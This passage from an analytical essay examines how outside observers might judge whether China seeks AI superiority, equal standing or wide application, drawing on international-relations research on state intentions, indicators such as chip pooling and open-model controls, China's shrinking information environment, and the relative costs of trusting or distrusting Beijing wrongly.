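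Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. Britain's military chiefs thought Germany would avoid war while the military balance was against it. In the autumn of 1936 they began to see its aims as more hostile, because its build-up seemed headed for superiority and not just parity. Counting weapons gave them a poor idea of timing. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

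Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts based their estimates of future Soviet forces on assumptions about Soviet aims, then used those estimates as evidence of the aims. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI. Someone who is sure that China is racing for AGI will tend to believe rumours of hidden chip stockpiles, and may later cite the stockpiles as proof of the race.

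Some US officials, both hawkish and dovish, held to their prior beliefs about Soviet intentions despite contrary evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, was unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions, and Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, did not see the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a sign of expansionist aims. *How Credible Are China's Foreign Policy Signals?* describes a similar split over Beijing, in which optimists find China's cooperative acts credible and explain away the assertive ones, while pessimists do the reverse.

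Costly signals can still have some effect. In a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how determined members of Israel's parliament thought a country was. The size of the effect varied with the members' general outlook on foreign policy. But the experiment was about showing determination to stand firm, and reassuring another country is probably harder.

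Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. Her findings suggest that Trump's impression of Xi in Shenzhen may influence American policy more than any estimate of Chinese computing power, and that the Pentagon will keep counting chips and warheads. Neither personal impressions nor these counts are a good way to tell whether China wants equality or the lead.

### Rosato's case that nobody can know

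Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, thinks the search for such evidence is hopeless. By intentions he means a state's plans for using or threatening force. Only a handful of people know these plans, and they have strong reasons to hide them or lie about them. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, rejects each of the indirect methods for inferring a state's intentions.

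One way to judge a country's intentions is to infer them from its goals or political system. Rosato argues that goals are hard to establish, since historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. Even knowing the goal might not help, because a country that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying its rival. Intentions are also hard to infer from behaviour, because great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything, most weapons can serve for both attack and defence, and powerful countries break the rules of the institutions they join. Past behaviour is a guide only if the leader, his goals and his circumstances have all stayed the same.

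Finally, Rosato argues that even if Washington somehow learned exactly what Xi's current plans were, it could not know what he or his successor would plan in ten years. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and a fully risen China is virtually inevitable.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *International Security*. Glaser and Kydd had already argued that restraint can reveal something about a state's motives when it requires sacrifice. Yoder accepts much of Rosato's pessimism about rising powers but not the conclusion that reassurance is impossible. His earlier article, *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), models an established power that adopts limited containment, well short of war. This gives a hostile rising power less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes more believable.

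Chip controls may have this effect on Chinese cooperation, but they also make China's own chip-building less informative.

Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, are more hopeful about what documents can show. They think outsiders can work out China's priorities from its published speeches, plans and commentaries if they compare what it tells foreigners with what it tells its own officials. In their view, the leadership is mainly concerned with national unity and staying in power, and fears that the United States wants to end both. Their interpretation makes the equal-standing reading more plausible, though Gruffydd-Jones's objection to the Kang study, that texts show only what China claims to want, also applies here.

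Rosato is right that nobody can be certain, and his point about the future is very hard to answer. But a government doesn't need certainty to choose a policy, and raising its chance of being right from 50 to 86 percent would be a large gain. His prediction also goes further than his premise. In a later book, Rosato argues that Britain and the United States distrusted each other even during their rapprochement around 1900. If so, two great powers can remain unsure of each other's intentions and still avoid a war.

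### Signs to watch for

The table lists six things outsiders could look for and what each reading predicts. The entries are judgements of likelihood, so a surprise in one row would not refute any of the readings.

| Indicator | Superiority | Equal standing | Application first | Seen by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state pools the best chips in one project | Likely if Beijing expects AGI soon | Possible if it fears an American breakthrough | Unlikely, because many users need chips | No; large clusters exist, but for many users |
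| The state closes the best open-weight models to foreigners | Likely once the models lead the world | Less likely, because open models prevent a monopoly | Unlikely, except to protect business or security | Partly; it has proposed controls, but releases continue |
| AI researchers face limits on travel | Likely | Likely | Fairly likely | Yes, according to press reports |
| The PLA signs secret AI contracts | Likely | Likely | Likely | Outsiders can't tell |
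| China accepts foreign inspection of its computing | Very unlikely, unless the limits mainly hold back the United States | Possible if both sides open up | Possible if the limits spare everyday AI | No |
| Behaviour after parity in models and compute | Keeps expanding even if the United States slows | Follows the American pace | Puts more money into use than into the largest models | Not yet observable |

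The rows on travel and secret contracts barely help us choose between the readings. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. Any government with valuable secrets might do that, especially if it thought the travellers could be questioned or recruited. Secret contracts are also weak evidence, because armed forces everywhere sign them.

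#### Pooling chips

ChinaTalk told readers to watch for concentrated resources together with a change in official tone, and part of this has since happened. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. In October the company Sugon showed the hardware of a system that can connect more than 100,000 Chinese AI cards. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had said nobody in China was building a system that large.

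The plans for this equipment don't resemble a secret push for AGI. Sugon will offer its system to universities, research institutes, companies and even individuals (Wang and Ma, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware*, 2026). Officials want the national grid to make computing as easy to get as electric light, and they expect the work to take decades (China Daily, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026). Two private companies, the chipmaker Moore Threads and the cloud provider JD Cloud, also plan to build their own cluster of 100,000 chips and rent it to other firms (Global Times, *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*, 2026).

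All of this fits the application-first reading best. But these are announcements in state media, and a government that controlled a national grid could quietly reserve part of it. The size of the largest single site matters more than the national total, because training one model on chips in distant cities is hard. If Sugon's system stopped taking outside customers and its engineers stopped publishing, the superiority reading would become more likely, but so would a rushed defensive effort to match an American breakthrough.

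#### Closing the models

In July 2026 Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks partly to worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters.

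Days later a social media account tied to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and online connections without new permission, but a company that handed over the technology itself would come under the controls. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also told companies to keep selling "as usual".

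The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it could shut off the supply of open models, without doing so yet (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026). Webster had noticed the same ambivalence in Xi's July speech and concluded that the government had not decided how to balance openness with control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

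A registration system is useful to a government with any of the three aims, so its existence does little to distinguish them. The first refusal could be more informative, depending on the model. If officials blocked one that trailed the American frontier but was good at hacking, they would probably be worried about security. Only blocking the world's best model would suggest that they were guarding a lead.

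#### Inspection and parity

China has not offered inspection of its data centres, and its arms control white paper contains no request for such inspections. This should count only slightly against the equal-standing reading, as the illustrative figures show. An offer would be much more informative, particularly if China made it after catching up with the United States and accepted limits that required it to give something up.

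China's behaviour after parity would be the best evidence, but it would come late and, as the Soviet missile programme showed, would still need careful interpretation. If China kept building, analysts would want to know whether the state was ordering the expansion or just failing to stop companies and provinces from competing.

### Fewer sources and staged ones

Several of these signs are becoming harder to see. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), by a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, describes how Beijing has restricted material that foreigners used to read freely. Chinese ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022, according to the German research institute MERICS. The government withheld all of its latest five-year plan for science and innovation. In 2023, foreign subscribers lost some or all of their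 access to China's main archive of academic journals. Other access returned in 2024, but some journals on national security remained closed.

There are also fewer foreigners in China. *The New York Times* had 12 correspondents there in 2008 and two by 2024. Around 15,000 American students a year went there in the early 2010s, compared with 700 in 2023. Victor thinks the most important loss may be in what Chinese contacts know, which more visas could not restore. Xi now makes decisions with a smaller circle, so the professors and diplomats who talk to foreigners know less about what the leadership thinks.

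Outsiders still have far more to read than they did under Mao, and Scobell and He are right that official texts remain plentiful. But the sources researchers need to check those texts are disappearing. China's regulators have told data companies to limit foreign access to procurement notices, patents and company records, the kinds of sources CSET used in its studies of the PLA. Researchers can make this worse by publishing. In 2023, colleagues criticized two Washington think tanks because Beijing had closed off sources after the think tanks cited them.

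Secrecy under Xi extends well beyond military matters. In 2023 the government also stopped publishing youth unemployment figures for several months, after they reached 21.3 percent. If officials hide embarrassing economic data as well as military plans, a missing AI document is only slightly more likely under the superiority reading than under the others. A sudden silence in one narrow field, while researchers in neighbouring fields kept publishing, would be stronger evidence. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

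Beijing may stage what it does release. It can show a cluster to deter or impress foreigners and hide a better one, much as Work says it does with missiles. It could also open a few harmless data centres to visitors to look cooperative. A visit would count as much as the 0.86 in the example suggests only if inspectors chose the sites themselves.

Even a perfect understanding of China's present policy would eventually go out of date. Xi was 73 at the end of 2026, and his successor may want something else. Circumstances can also change a policy without a change of leader, as they did with foreign bases. Analysts therefore need to discount old evidence, including evidence that favours their own view. For example, a restriction on Nvidia's chips that suggested little urgency in 2026 would be much weaker evidence of the government's attitude if an American company automated its research in 2028.

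### What each mistake would cost

Since nobody will have conclusive evidence soon, governments have to consider which error would do less harm. If Washington assumed deception when China would have stopped at parity, it would probably spend more on the race, reject agreements that would have held, and tighten controls that give Beijing further reason to compete. Scobell and He warn that worst-case assumptions can be self-fulfilling, and add that Beijing makes the same mistake when it infers American aims from American power.

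The worst outcome of this error is a war that neither government wanted. Patell and Guest describe how a country might attack first if it believed a rival was about to gain an AI advantage large enough to threaten the country's survival. If Washington wrongly concluded that China wanted such an advantage and raced to get one itself, Beijing would fear that the United States was about to gain one.

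Washington could also take China's statements as sincere when China was waiting for a chance to pull ahead. It might then relax chip controls, slow its own AI work and accept weak inspections, only to find that China had taken the lead and no longer needed to cooperate. This mistake would be worst if AI began to speed up its own development, because Washington might then never catch up.

How much evidence a government should demand depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose Washington must choose between a hard policy and a soft one, and wrongly trusting China would be three times as bad as wrongly distrusting it. The hard policy then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that China seeks superiority is above one in four. In the earlier example, that chance was 47 percent after the reassuring speech, so the speech should not change the policy. It was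 14 percent after China accepted an inspected limit, which would justify the soft policy. If wrongly trusting China were ten times as bad, the threshold would be one in eleven, or about 9 percent, and even the inspected limit would not justify the soft policy.

Real governments have more than two options. American laboratories can protect their models from theft whatever China wants. An agreement can also begin with a small, inspected limit and expand only if both sides keep to it. A government that wanted superiority could comply with the early steps without giving up much, as Yoder's argument predicts, so the later steps would have to require larger concessions.
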